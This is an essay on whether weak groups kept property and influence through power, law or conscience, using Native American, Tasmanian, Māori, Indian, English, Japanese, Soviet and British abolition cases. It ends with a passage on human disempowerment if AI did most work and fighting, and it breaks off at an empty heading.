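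Such rules would be useful to the creatures. Hume leaves this out because he judges the rules by their use to society, and he thinks masters and creatures this unequal do not form a society. A critic could fairly reply that Hume has assumed what he needed to prove.

Hume thought animals were in this position, but he did not say the same of Native Americans. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same relation to them, and that Europeans had then abandoned justice and even humanity in how they treated them. He shared the prejudice that Native Americans were barbarous, but he described their treatment as the result of a temptation and did not defend it.

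Hume was describing what the strong would owe the creatures, which he thought was kindness, and not predicting cruelty. But he also wrote that the creatures would hold their possessions only by permission. That suggests real peoples will lose more of what they have as they become less able to resist, unless their neighbours are kind. Hume himself gave a reason to doubt that they would be. Course notes from Pomona College quote a 1752 essay in which he remarked on how little humanity slaveholders showed after a lifetime of authority over others.

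### Is kindness enough?

Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, argues that kindness is too weak a safeguard, even as Hume describes it. People may feel for distant strangers, but they mostly help those close to them, and Hume treats much of this help as admirable but optional. Kindness also lets the stronger party decide what is good for the weaker one. In an example Zagorac takes from the philosopher Michael Ridge, space travellers find a less advanced people whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The inhabitants understand the danger but refuse to leave, and the travellers move them anyway for the inhabitants' own good. President Andrew Jackson defended the removal of Native Americans in similar terms.

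Other critics object that Hume's argument would leave some people out. Martha Nussbaum thinks it excludes people with disabilities. Brian Barry pointed out that humans could be the weaker species if they met one with far better technology.

In *Hume on Resentment*, Baier (1980) defends a milder reading, in which Hume meant only that the creatures could not depend on the strong to include them. She argues that a group can have rights without the power to demand them, since adults make laws that give children rights. Simon Hope, as summarised by Zagorac, stresses that Hume was writing about a separate species. Hope thinks human beings depend on one another too much for any human group to be so powerless.

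Hope seems to be right that no people has been quite as helpless as Hume's creatures. All the peoples in this section could do some harm to those who wanted their land, though they differed in how much and for how long. Their histories therefore test Hume's idea only as a matter of degree.

### Treaties in North America

The United States at first bought most Native land because taking it was too dangerous. The Iroquois had bargained from strength in colonial times, according to Commonplace's *Indian Treaties Redux*, a review of a history by Colin Calloway. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that by 1786 they had joined the Cherokee, the Shawnee and several other nations in a formal alliance. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that the country found "an Indian war too serious a thing to risk" over a few intruders on Native land, and that he preferred to send soldiers against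 them.

After the War of 1812, Native nations could no longer expect help from Britain, and Plains Humanities, a University of Nebraska reference site, notes that the population balance had swung towards European Americans. A 1790 law also prevented the nations from selling land to anyone but the federal government, so they could not look for a better offer. As more settlers arrived, the likely outcome of refusing a treaty got worse, so a treaty could be better than war and still leave a nation with less than it had before contact.

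Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, used software to compare the wording of almost 600 treaties and later agreements signed between 1784 and 1911 and measure how their terms changed. The software placed documents with similar language close together on a scale. Spirling interpreted the scale by checking it against treaties whose character historians already knew. He found that it ran from mild to harsh, depending mainly on how much land and how many resources a Native nation had to give up.

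*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), a summary of earlier research, reports little sign that the terms of agreements changed in 1871, when Congress ended formal treaty-making and the House of Representatives gained a larger say. The terms had become harsher about fifty years earlier, in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the Native nations weaker. The summary concludes that the exact procedure makes little difference when one side has overwhelming power.

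The timing is good evidence that the reform of 1871 mattered little, but weaker evidence that power caused the change, because settlers' demand for land was growing at the same time.

A treaty's wording does not show whether the United States honoured it. In 1851 and early 1852, federal agents signed 18 treaties with nations in California, under which the nations would keep about 8.5 million acres. The Senate rejected all 18 and kept them secret. Senator John Weller of California explained that white miners would enter the reservations as soon as digging there became profitable, and that the whole army could not expel them.

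### The removal of the Cherokee

Jefferson wanted the eastern nations to assimilate or move west of the Mississippi, as *Indian Removal and the Cherokee Cases* (2025) describes. The Cherokee did much of what American officials had asked. They expanded their farms, published a newspaper and adopted a written constitution in 1827, and the richest Cherokee owned enslaved people. Georgia responded by extending its laws over Cherokee land and barring Native people from testifying against white people in court.

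In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president exchange land in the west for the territory of Native nations in the east. The House approved it by 102 votes to 97, so it would have failed if three supporters had switched sides. Many white voters opposed the policy. Gray and Jenkins (2023) find that removal affected members' election results more than any other issue Congress voted on before the 1830 elections. In districts hostile to President Jackson, members who had supported removal won less often than those who had opposed it. The Cherokee had some influence over people who had little to fear from them, but not quite enough to defeat the bill.

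The Cherokee also went to court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia had imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living there without a state licence. The state ignored the ruling and held him until the next year, and President Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokee from it. The Cherokee had formal power, since the country's highest court had confirmed their right, but nobody with soldiers was willing to enforce that right.

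In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up all the nation's land in the east. The Cherokee government had not authorized them, and the principal chief, John Ross, protested with the support of most of the nation. The Senate ratified the treaty with the minimum number of votes required. In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began rounding up those who had not left, and some 16,000 people had to move to what is now Oklahoma. Historians often estimate that about 4,000 people died, though the records are poor.

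The Seminole of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842. About 1,500 American soldiers died, mostly of disease, and the war cost more than $20 million. The army still deported most of the Seminole, but it eventually stopped hunting for the last few hundred, who stayed in the swamps of southern Florida. Their descendants still live there.

Others stayed without fighting a war. *Beyond Removal* (Dinwoodie, 2017) reports that 65,000 Native people left the South within ten years of the Removal Act, but that thousands remained.

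### How much land Native nations lost

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (Farrell, Burow and colleagues, 2021) estimated tribes' total land loss in the United States, excluding Alaska and Hawaii, by comparing each tribe's earliest documented locations with its recognised land today. Tribes once had a recorded presence across about 7.01 million square kilometres and now have 0.43 million, a loss of 93.9 per cent.

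That calculation counts each place once, even if several tribes used it. Farrell and colleagues also added up every tribe's area separately, so that a place used by three tribes counts three times. By this measure, the tribes lost 98.9 per cent of their land. About 42 per cent of the tribes have no recognised land at all. Those that still have land hold an average of 2.6 per cent of their former area, and half of them hold 0.4 per cent or less.

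These percentages are less exact than they look. Farrell and colleagues credited a tribe with a whole county if it had territory in any part of it, which probably exaggerates the original area and therefore the loss. Other factors lower the estimated loss. Some tribes are missing from the records, and the present-day total includes large census areas in Oklahoma where most of the land no longer belongs to Native people. The earliest records of a tribe may also date from shortly before its last forced move, when it had already lost land.

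The loss was enormous under any reasonable correction. But the study does not compare stronger nations with weaker ones, so it provides little evidence about how much of the loss power explains.

### Tasmania

Historians of Tasmania have found that negotiation with the Tasmanians was possible, although some writers treat them as having been too weak to bargain. Guive, for example, claims in *The case for AI property rights* that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

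Most estimates of Tasmania's Aboriginal population when the British settled there in 1803 fall between 3,000 and 8,000. The wool trade attracted settlers, and the government gave them land. The colonial population grew from about 2,000 in 1817 to more than 12,000 in 1824 and about 24,000 in 1830. Sheep took over the open grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. The settlers had convicts to work for them, so they had little need for Aboriginal labour.

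From about 1824, Aboriginal groups fought what colonists called the Black War. The historian Nicholas Clements found that these groups mostly attacked isolated huts and stockmen by day, while colonists tended to attack Aboriginal camps at night. Estimates suggest that more than 200 colonists and between 600 and 1,000 Aboriginal people died. Some settlers abandoned their farms.

In 1828 the lieutenant-governor, George Arthur, ordered Aboriginal people out of the settled districts and then declared martial law. In late 1830 some 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers spent about seven weeks sweeping across the south-east of the island in a line. They captured two people and killed two. The Aboriginal groups remained hard to catch, but they could not replace the people they lost, while colonists kept arriving.

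Arthur also tried to negotiate. His first order in 1828 allowed for passes, to be arranged with Aboriginal leaders, that would let their groups cross settled land, but little came of it. In 1830 he sent George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, to travel the island with Aboriginal companions and persuade people to stop fighting. Robinson wrote in his journal in August 1831 that he had offered terms to Mannalargenna, a leader from the north-east, under which Aboriginal people could stay in their own districts and would receive food and clothing if the attacks ended.

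On the last day of 1831 Robinson reached the 26 survivors of the Oyster Bay and Big River nations, whom the colonists feared most. They went with him to Hobart, apparently expecting Arthur to deal with their complaints, and within two weeks Arthur had sent them to Flinders Island, off the north-east coast.

Henry Reynolds argued in 1995 that Robinson's promises amounted to a treaty that the colony broke. Eight Aboriginal men on Flinders Island had made much the same claim in a petition to Queen Victoria in 1846. They wrote that they had not been taken prisoner but had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur, and that they had kept their side of it.

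Arthur had good reason to offer terms while attacks were driving settlers off their farms, but much less reason to honour those terms once the fighting ended. This was another commitment problem. By 1831, though, refusing to deal might have ended even worse. Arthur told London in 1835 that it had been a great mistake not to make a treaty when the British first arrived, while the colonists were still weak.

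About 200 people went to Flinders Island in all. Most died there, many from lung disease, and only 47 were left when the government moved the survivors back to the Tasmanian mainland in 1847. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait.

### Māori New Zealand

The Māori were in a much stronger position when Britain took over New Zealand in 1840. They numbered perhaps 80,000, compared with about 2,000 Europeans. Many Māori had muskets and had long used them against one another, and the first towns bought much of their food from Māori farmers. More than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain that year. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, whereas the Māori text let the chiefs keep full authority over their lands. Both texts promised that Māori could keep their land for as long as they wished.

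By 1858 there were slightly more Europeans than Māori in New Zealand, and in the 1860s the two sides fought over land and authority. Māori built trenches and bunkers that could withstand artillery. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 defenders drove back an assault by about 1,700 troops. But Britain had sent more than 10,000 soldiers, and Māori fighters could not stay away from their crops for long. The colony confiscated about three million acres, some of it from tribes that had not fought against the government. It later returned or paid for roughly half, though often not to the original owners.

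In 1867 the New Zealand parliament created four seats for Māori and gave all Māori men the vote, twelve years before all European men had it. Māori should have had about fifteen seats based on population alone, so their four members could seldom change a result. The government wanted to prevent another war and to reward Māori who had fought on its side. The seats also served a party purpose by giving the North Island extra members to balance new ones for South Island gold miners.

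Neither the treaty nor the seats protected most Māori land. The government had already bought most of the South Island, where few Māori lived, in the 1840s and 1850s. From 1865 a new court converted tribal ownership into titles in the names of a few individuals, who could sell without the consent of the rest. Māori owned about four-fifths of the North Island in 1860 and little more than a third by the early 1890s. They lost far more through such sales than through confiscation. Their strength had won them a treaty, wartime victories and a few seats, but by the 1890s Europeans outnumbered them by more than ten to one.

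The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of New Zealand, are perhaps closer to Hume's creatures. In 1835 some 900 people from two Māori tribes landed there with guns. The Moriori numbered about 1,700, but their old law forbade killing, and their leaders decided to keep it and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed perhaps 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about 100 Moriori survived. In 1870 a colonial court awarded the conquerors more than 97 per cent of the land.

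The Moriori outnumbered the invaders and might have fought them off, at least for a time. They were unwilling rather than unable to use violence, but the invaders were just as free to take what they wanted.

### British India

India had too many people for Britain to replace with settlers. In 1901 about 170,000 Europeans lived there among 294 million people. Britain wanted India's taxes, trade and soldiers, all of which depended on leaving most Indians where they were. The East India Company, which ruled much of India until 1858, had conquered it with mostly Indian armies.

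The Company also annexed several states whose princes it considered heirless or incompetent. In 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. Most princes stayed loyal or neutral. The governor-general, Charles Canning, later compared their states to a breakwater in a storm. When the British government took over from the Company in 1858, it promised to respect the princes' rights and said it wanted no more territory. More than 500 princes still ruled about two-fifths of the country when the British left in 1947.

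The Indian princes survived after 1858 because they governed large areas cheaply for Britain and could help contain another revolt. None of them could have defeated the British army alone, but their usefulness gave them leverage that their subjects lacked. When famine struck in 1876, the colonial government kept relief spending low and allowed grain exports to continue. More than five million people had died by 1878.

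### Why outcomes differed

Settlers' demand for land can matter as much as a people's ability to resist. Suppose land is worth 10 units to a government if settlers have it, and the present inhabitants provide 3 units in taxes and trade if they stay. Driving them out gains the government 7 units, so they are safe only if their resistance would cost it more than that. If they provide 12 units instead, the government has no reason to drive them out, even if they cannot resist at all. Tasmania was closer to the first case and India to the second.

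In the late 1830s, officials in Michigan urged about 8,000 Native people to move west, and only 651 did. Michigan's Native people were no better armed than the Cherokee, but demand for land was much weaker than in Georgia because fewer farmers wanted to settle so far north. They also had money from earlier treaties, and some used it to buy land at public sales.

Disease killed many people and also changed the balance of power. Estimates of the population north of central Mexico at the time of European contact range from 1.2 million to 18 million. The 1900 United States census counted about 237,000 Native Americans. Disease was often a reason for Native nations' weakness, since those that had lost most of their people to smallpox could do less to keep settlers out. In India, disease may have helped the inhabitants, because malaria and cholera killed so many Europeans.

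The number of Cherokee in the east rose from about 12,400 in 1809 to 16,500 in 1835, so disease does not explain what happened to them. Georgia's white population grew much faster, from about 53,000 in 1790 to 297,000 in 1830. In Tasmania there is little evidence of a major epidemic before the Black War, though few colonists were in a position to record one.

Divided authority made treaties less reliable. George Washington sent General Josiah Harmar to evict settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Native nations, but more settlers kept coming. A government may sign a treaty sincerely and still be unable to control its citizens. Guive gives lack of police as one reason Jackson abandoned the Cherokee. Yet the federal government found 7,000 men to remove the Cherokee in 1838. It could also have found men to keep settlers out, but it chose to use force on behalf of people who could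 vote.

Racial ideology made dispossession easier to justify. Georgia banned Native testimony, for example, so a Cherokee had no means of proving in court that a white thief had taken his property. But British officials held racist views about Indians, Māori and Tasmanians, so these views do not explain why the three peoples fared so differently. The conquest of the Moriori shows that a stronger group could enslave a weaker one without any European ideas about race.

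Relative power is a fairly good guide to when peoples lost their land. Treaty terms in the United States worsened as Native nations grew weaker, and Māori lost most of their North Island land after settlers outnumbered them. They lost most of the South Island earlier, when Māori still outnumbered Europeans in the country as a whole but few Māori lived on that island. Relative power is a poorer guide to how much land each people kept, because that also depended on what the stronger side wanted. Fighting did not always improve a weaker people's position. Aboriginal attacks in Tasmania led Arthur to offer terms, but they also convinced many settlers that they would be safe only when every Aboriginal person had gone.

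## Have law or conscience protected people with little power?

The Cherokee, the Moriori and the Aboriginal Tasmanians lost their land to people who did not treat them as equals under the same laws. A weak group that is treated this way may be safer, because taking its property could alarm every other owner. People with power may also protect a weak group because they think it is right.

### Why owners might defend one another

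Guive asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to do it and would easily win a war. He thinks concern for Alaskans is part of the reason, but the main one is fear. Owners elsewhere would wonder if they were next, and many would stop working and investing. On this view, property is a convention that each owner keeps because the others do, and even a defenceless owner is safe as long as robbing him would break the convention. Hume gave a similar account in 1740, comparing property to two men who row a boat in rhythm without having promised each other anything.

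Guive uses the argument to support property rights for AI systems, but it would apply to any weak owner. Alaska is an imperfect example because Alaskans have two senators and many relatives in other states.

Suppose ten equal owners produce 100 units a year, or 10 each, and nine of them seize the tenth's property without a fight. If output stays at 100, each of the nine gets 11.1 units. If frightened owners invest less and output falls to 90, each gets 10, the same as before. The nine therefore end up worse off only if output falls by more than 10 per cent, the share the victim owned. If five owners rob the other five, output has to fall by more than half before the robbers are worse off.

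So fear protects a group best when the group owns little. This protection also depends on whether the remaining owners can tell that they are safe. If the nine pick their victim by lot, each of them has reason to worry about being picked next year, but if they pick the only foreigner, the rest may keep investing as before. Guive accepts that his argument works only if the takers would lose more than they gained by switching to a different rule about whose property is secure, such as "everyone except foreigners".

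### The English commons

In 1750 the land in more than a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Farmers owned strips scattered across large open fields. Local people also had rights, many based on custom, to use land they did not own outright. They could graze animals on the fields after the harvest, cut turf for fuel and dig clay or stone for building.

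Enclosure abolished the common rights and divided the land into compact private farms. For a long time, anyone who wanted to enclose a whole parish needed the agreement of every landowner in it. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, describe the procedure that let Parliament override those who objected, which landowners used widely from about 1750:

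1. Landowners who wanted to enclose hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting and fixed the petition to the church door on three summer Sundays.
2. They sent the bill to Parliament with a list of the parish's landowners, which gave the value of each holding and whether its owner was for, against or indifferent. Parliament usually expected the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land by value to agree, though it set no official threshold until 1836.
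3. A committee of MPs checked the bill against Parliament's rules. If the committee approved it, the House voted.
4. Commissioners, usually three men named in the bill, listened to people's claims and then divided the land. Anyone who disagreed with them could go to court.

Parliament counted consent by the value of the land each person owned, so one owner with 800 acres could outvote forty owners with five acres each, if all the land was equally good. People who used the common but owned no land were not counted.

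The commissioners gave land to people who could prove their rights, but some rights were much easier to prove than others, and some brought no compensation. Tithe owners, who could claim a tenth of the harvest, often did well. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families, one of which owned the tithes, held 63 per cent of the parish after enclosure. Small farmers had to pay their share of the lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences, which averaged at least £12 an acre. A man with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year. Some probably had to sell. A Cato Institute summary of the research reports that the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open.

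If taking people's rights frightened other owners, farming should have suffered. To test this, Heldring and colleagues compared 1,163 parishes that Parliament had enclosed with about 2,500 that it had not. Parishes with the most to gain were more likely to apply, so a simple comparison would mislead. But enclosure also depended partly on luck, because local MPs usually sat on the committees and some groups of MPs passed more bills than others. The researchers therefore used the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes, which helps to predict whether a parish was enclosed but should have had little to do with the quality of its own land.

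By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent. It also raised the Gini coefficient for land by 0.22, from an average of 0.74. The coefficient runs from 0, when all holdings are equal, to 1, when one person has everything. The 45 per cent applies only to parishes whose enclosure depended on how Parliament treated such bills. Heldring and colleagues put the average effect across all parishes 75 to 78 per cent lower, which would be a rise of 10 or 11 per cent. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated a difference of only 1.9 per cent between enclosed and open parishes. Wheat yields also don't measure the grazing and fuel that villagers lost.

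Even the lowest of these estimates is a rise, so there is no sign that enclosure discouraged farmers from investing. Most of the people with money to invest had asked for enclosure, and it gave them a firmer title than before. Historians since Karl Marx, who called enclosure robbery, have found little corruption, and the commissioners seem to have followed the rules with some care. The law gave a small landowner with a good title at least an allotment in exchange. It gave least to people who had depended on custom, such as a family whose right to cut turf had never been written down.

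### The samurai's stipends

Japan's samurai had a much better recognised claim than English cottagers. They were a hereditary class of warriors and officials whose lords paid them stipends in rice. With their families, they made up about 5 or 6 per cent of the population. When the new Meiji government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, it took over the payments. Two years later it introduced conscription, so commoners could do the samurai's fighting, but the stipends still took up nearly a third of government spending.

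The government first taxed the stipends and offered to buy them out. In 1876 it required all holders, some 310,000 people, to exchange their stipends for bonds worth about 174 million yen in total. This cut the annual cost from roughly 17 million yen to under 12 million in interest, though the government also had to repay the bonds over the next thirty years.

The largest stipends became bonds worth five years' income at 5 per cent interest, so their holders received only about a quarter of their former yearly income. The smallest became bonds worth 14 years' income at 7 per cent, which nominally paid 98 per cent of the former income. But earlier cuts had already reduced the small stipends, and the price of rice about doubled between 1877 and 1880. Most holders got a bond worth around 415 yen, which paid 29 yen a year, less than a labourer could earn.

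Some samurai rebelled. The largest revolt began in early 1877 in Satsuma, in the far south-west. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, had helped to bring the government to power, and thirty thousand or more men joined him. By September, a larger army made up mostly of conscripts had defeated them, together with police units that included many former samurai. The war cost the government about 42 million yen, more than two years' spending on the old stipends. The rebels had the means to resist, but by then the government could win without the samurai as a class.

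Farmers did better. In late 1876 they rioted over the land tax, which provided most of the government's revenue, and in January 1877 the government cut it from 3 to 2.5 per cent of the value of the land. The government depended on farmers, and it made this cut within six months of reducing the income of a group it no longer needed.

Other owners do not seem to have taken the loss of the stipends as a warning. The government had been giving farmers title deeds to their land since 1872, and new rules let bondholders use their bonds as capital for banks. There were about 150 of these banks by the end of the decade. A former samurai with a bond or a bank share also had something to lose if the government fell. This is a fairly weak test, though, because many people saw a stipend as pay for a job that had ended, and a farmer who agreed could see the stipends end without fearing for his land.

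### War Communism

Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks took property on a far wider scale. Under the policy later called War Communism, they nationalised industry without compensation, banned most private trade and requisitioned grain from peasants. By 1920 Russia's large factories produced perhaps a fifth of what they had before the First World War. Guive treats this as an example of what happens when a state abolishes property rights.

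The collapse of industry had other causes too. Output was already falling in 1917 and had dropped much further by the time the government nationalised most large firms in June 1918. The civil war then cut factories off from the coal of the Donets basin and the oil of Baku, so they would have had very little fuel even if the government had respected every owner's rights. Foreign powers also blockaded the ports, and hungry workers went back to their villages.

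The effect on farming is easier to trace to the policy. Officials tried to take whatever a household grew beyond its own needs, so a peasant who sowed an extra field could expect to work it for nothing. But war had also taken men and horses from the farms, and the famine of 1921 and 1922, which killed about five million people, followed a severe drought. The last large anti-Bolshevik army in European Russia left in November 1920, and the government replaced requisitioning with a tax in March 1921. Because peace and the right to sell grain came within a few months of each other, the recovery that followed could owe something to both.

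Stalin's collectivisation of farming is a better test, since the country was at peace. From late 1929 officials forced peasants to give their land and animals to collective farms. Many peasants killed their animals first, and other animals starved for lack of fodder. By 1933 the country had lost about half its cattle and horses, and more than five million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933, partly because the state kept taking grain. This supports Guive's claim that broad seizure ruins production. It gives less support to his claim that the ruin deters seizure, because Stalin kept the collective farms. Lenin had retreated in 1921, but he faced a large peasant revolt in Tambov province and a mutiny by sailors at Kronstadt as well as a ruined economy.

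The English and Japanese cases differ from the Soviet ones mainly in who had reason to fear losing property. English landowners could see that enclosure took customary rights but left them their estates, and Japanese farmers had no samurai stipends to lose. In both countries the authorities took something clearly defined and, in the same years, made other people's titles more secure. Under War Communism, anyone with a workshop or some spare grain could be the next to lose it. Even when other owners feel safe, production can fall because the people who lost their property were the ones who knew how to run the businesses, as happened when Uganda expelled its Asian business owners. Neither the English commoners nor the samurai were hard to replace in that way.

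### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

Enslaved people in the British Caribbean could not appeal to solidarity among owners, because the law treated them as property. Their best-known protectors were British people who did not know them. In the years before 1807, British ships carried about half of all enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the slave trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave traders.

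In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade lost it about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, and 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They call the campaign the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history.

| Cost to Britain | Share of national income, yearly average |
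|---|---|
| Lost slave trade, including supplies for traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Payment to slave owners in 1833 | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

These items add up to 1.95 per cent. The published total of 1.78 per cent excludes the exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies for slave traders. More importantly, most of the cost is income that Britain might have earned if it had kept trading in people, and estimating it means guessing about sixty years of trade that did not happen. The government's actual spending on suppression and payments to slave owners averaged 0.14 per cent. Rich countries gave a larger share, 0.23 per cent, in untied foreign aid between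 1975 and 1996.

Still, people at the time knew they were giving something up. In 1789 a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade, though they said they expected to lose exports if it ended. Self-interest does not explain such people well, but they were not wholly selfless either. Kaufmann and Pape find that the core of the movement was made up of Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. Many of them believed that God would punish the whole country for slavery. Dissenters also saw the planters as allies of the bishops and aristocrats who kept them out of public life.

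Conviction alone did not change the law. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, but the House of Lords let the bill lapse. By 1807 the conservatives who dominated Parliament wanted to look responsive to the public, and banning the trade threatened their own position less than extending the vote would have. The war may also have helped. Leon-Ablan (2026), in *Geopolitics and institutional change*, argues that British conquests in the Caribbean did much to win over Parliament because they added colonies with vast areas of unused sugar land. Planters in the older colonies had some reason to fear competition if newcomers could import enslaved workers to farm that land.

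After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters had about 21 per cent of the vote by Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, which was often more than the gap between the main parties. Governments found it safer to continue the campaign against the slave trade than to drop it. In 1841 a proposal to let in cheaper, slave-grown sugar helped bring down a government.

International law helped end the Atlantic slave trade. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, describes treaties, and the international and national courts that enforced them, as essential to ending it. But for decades slavers avoided capture by sailing under the flags of countries that had not agreed to searches. The British navy took some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), while slavers shipped roughly 525,000 people across the Atlantic in an average decade between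 1811 and 1850. Brazil signed a treaty against the trade in 1826 but largely ignored it. It began to enforce a ban in 1850, after British warships had entered its harbours and burned slave ships.

### Twenty million pounds for the owners

When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million, around 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, to compensate the owners of about 800,000 people. The freed people got no money. The Act made most of them keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", unpaid for up to 45 hours a week. Field workers were not due to be fully free until 1840.

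Most abolitionists disliked paying the owners because they thought nobody could rightfully own a person. Kaufmann and Pape think the payment passed because Parliament was full of wealthy men who did not want any precedent for taking private property, whatever the reason. This is the section's best evidence for the idea that owners defend one another. MPs who would never own a sugar estate protected those who did because they were concerned for their own land. The convention helped the slave owners, who were already well off, and part of their compensation was forced labour by the people they had enslaved.

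The MPs' fears may have been exaggerated. By 1865 the United States had freed nearly four million enslaved people, whose market value in 1860 was around $3 billion, and paid their owners almost nothing. Northern investors did not conclude that the government would take their railway shares next. But it took a civil war to overcome the American owners' resistance, while paying British owners under the 1833 settlement let Britain end slavery much more peacefully.

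### Revolt and conscience in 1833

Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. In the last days of 1831, thousands rose up in Jamaica in what became known as the Baptist War. They damaged about a tenth of the island's sugar estates, according to the Economic History Society's *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*, which puts the number killed in the suppression at around 500. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* reports that about 900 enslaved people and 14 planters died, and that more than 300 others were executed. The authorities hanged Samuel Sharpe, one of the leaders, in May 1832. A week later Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition.

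Slave revolts may have influenced Parliament through slave owners' finances. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, finds that MPs in England and Wales were more likely to vote for abolition if their constituents owned more slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. His explanation is that the revolts lowered the value of Caribbean property. For example, an owner who valued a plantation's workforce at £5,000 would refuse a government offer of £3,000, but if another revolt cut the value to £2,000, he might ask his MP to vote for abolition. On this account, the revolts gave enslaved people leverage even though every revolt failed, partly by making the owners' compensation look generous.

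The finding is still unpublished, and historians disagree about how much the revolts mattered. João Pedro Marques, in a book edited by Drescher and Emmer, calls the link between slave revolts and abolition an "overinterpretation". Enslaved people had rebelled for centuries without ending slavery, but in 1832, for the first time, a large public in Britain was ready to take their side.

Some of that public responded mainly to what happened to people like themselves. After the revolt, white Jamaicans burned Baptist and Methodist chapels and persecuted the missionaries. Haigh (2020) concludes that news of this, and the missionaries' speaking tour of Britain, did much to bring evangelicals into the final campaign. In 1833 nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation, almost twice as many as could vote. It is hard to say how much the revolt or these people would have achieved without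 the other. Parliament had defeated an emancipation bill in 1823, when the movement was already petitioning but had far fewer supporters in the Commons.

The end of apprenticeship better shows what outsiders' concern could do without a great revolt, though many apprentices were refusing to work under coercion. Abolitionists complained that the country had paid £20 million and still had slavery. In March 1838, 215 of 484 MPs voted to end apprenticeship at once, against the leaders of both parties. More petitions followed, and apprenticeship ended that August, two years early for field workers. By then the owners had received their compensation and had less to lose.

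Concern for enslaved people had less influence when it cost voters money every week. Many consumers and free traders wanted Parliament to remove the duties that kept slave-grown sugar expensive, and in 1846 it began to do so. Planters in Cuba and Brazil expanded, and by the end of the decade slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the peak of the trade in the 1780s. At the time, the British public was paying for about thirty warships off the African coast to stop the slavers.

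## Would people keep their influence if machines did the work and the fighting?

Enslaved people in the Caribbean had some leverage of their own, and by 1833 more than a million British people had signed petitions supporting them. If AI systems did nearly all work and fighting, most people in every country could lose their leverage at about the same time. There might then be no outside group strong enough to help them.

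### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without a revolt by AI systems or a plot by anyone. They use "alignment" to mean how far a system, whether an AI or a government, does what people want. Voting helps keep governments aligned with their citizens, but they think governments' need for people's work and cooperation may matter more. That need is easy to overlook because every government so far has had it.

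Taxes are the clearest case. Income tax and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue in the OECD countries, so a government loses money if its workers are ill or badly educated. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

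labour's share of income ÷ (1 + e × labour's share of income)

Here e measures how strongly the amount of taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If e is 1 and workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the maximum is 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or 37.5 per cent of output. If their share falls to 10 per cent, the maximum is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 per cent. Governments in most rich countries spend far more than that, so they would have to get most of their money elsewhere, probably from companies that own or use AI. That would give them more reason to maintain what those companies need, such as power stations, than to maintain schools.

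Governments also need soldiers and police, who may refuse orders, as the police in Belgrade did. Officials can resist less openly. A tax inspector may decline to harass an opposition newspaper, and a clerk may leak the order to do it. An AI system in either job would not refuse or leak orders unless someone had designed it to. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, elected politicians might struggle to understand what they were voting for.

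Each step in replacing people with AI would have an ordinary reason. AI systems may be cheaper and faster than officials, and they do not take bribes or build up a following. A country that kept people in every post might also fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people may live better than before but have less and less effect on what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

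Relative disempowerment can turn into absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while ordinary people's share falls from 90 per cent to 15. Their income rises from 90 units to 150. But if competition from AI companies for land and electricity doubles the price of what people buy, those 150 units will buy only what 75 did before.

### Who would decide instead?

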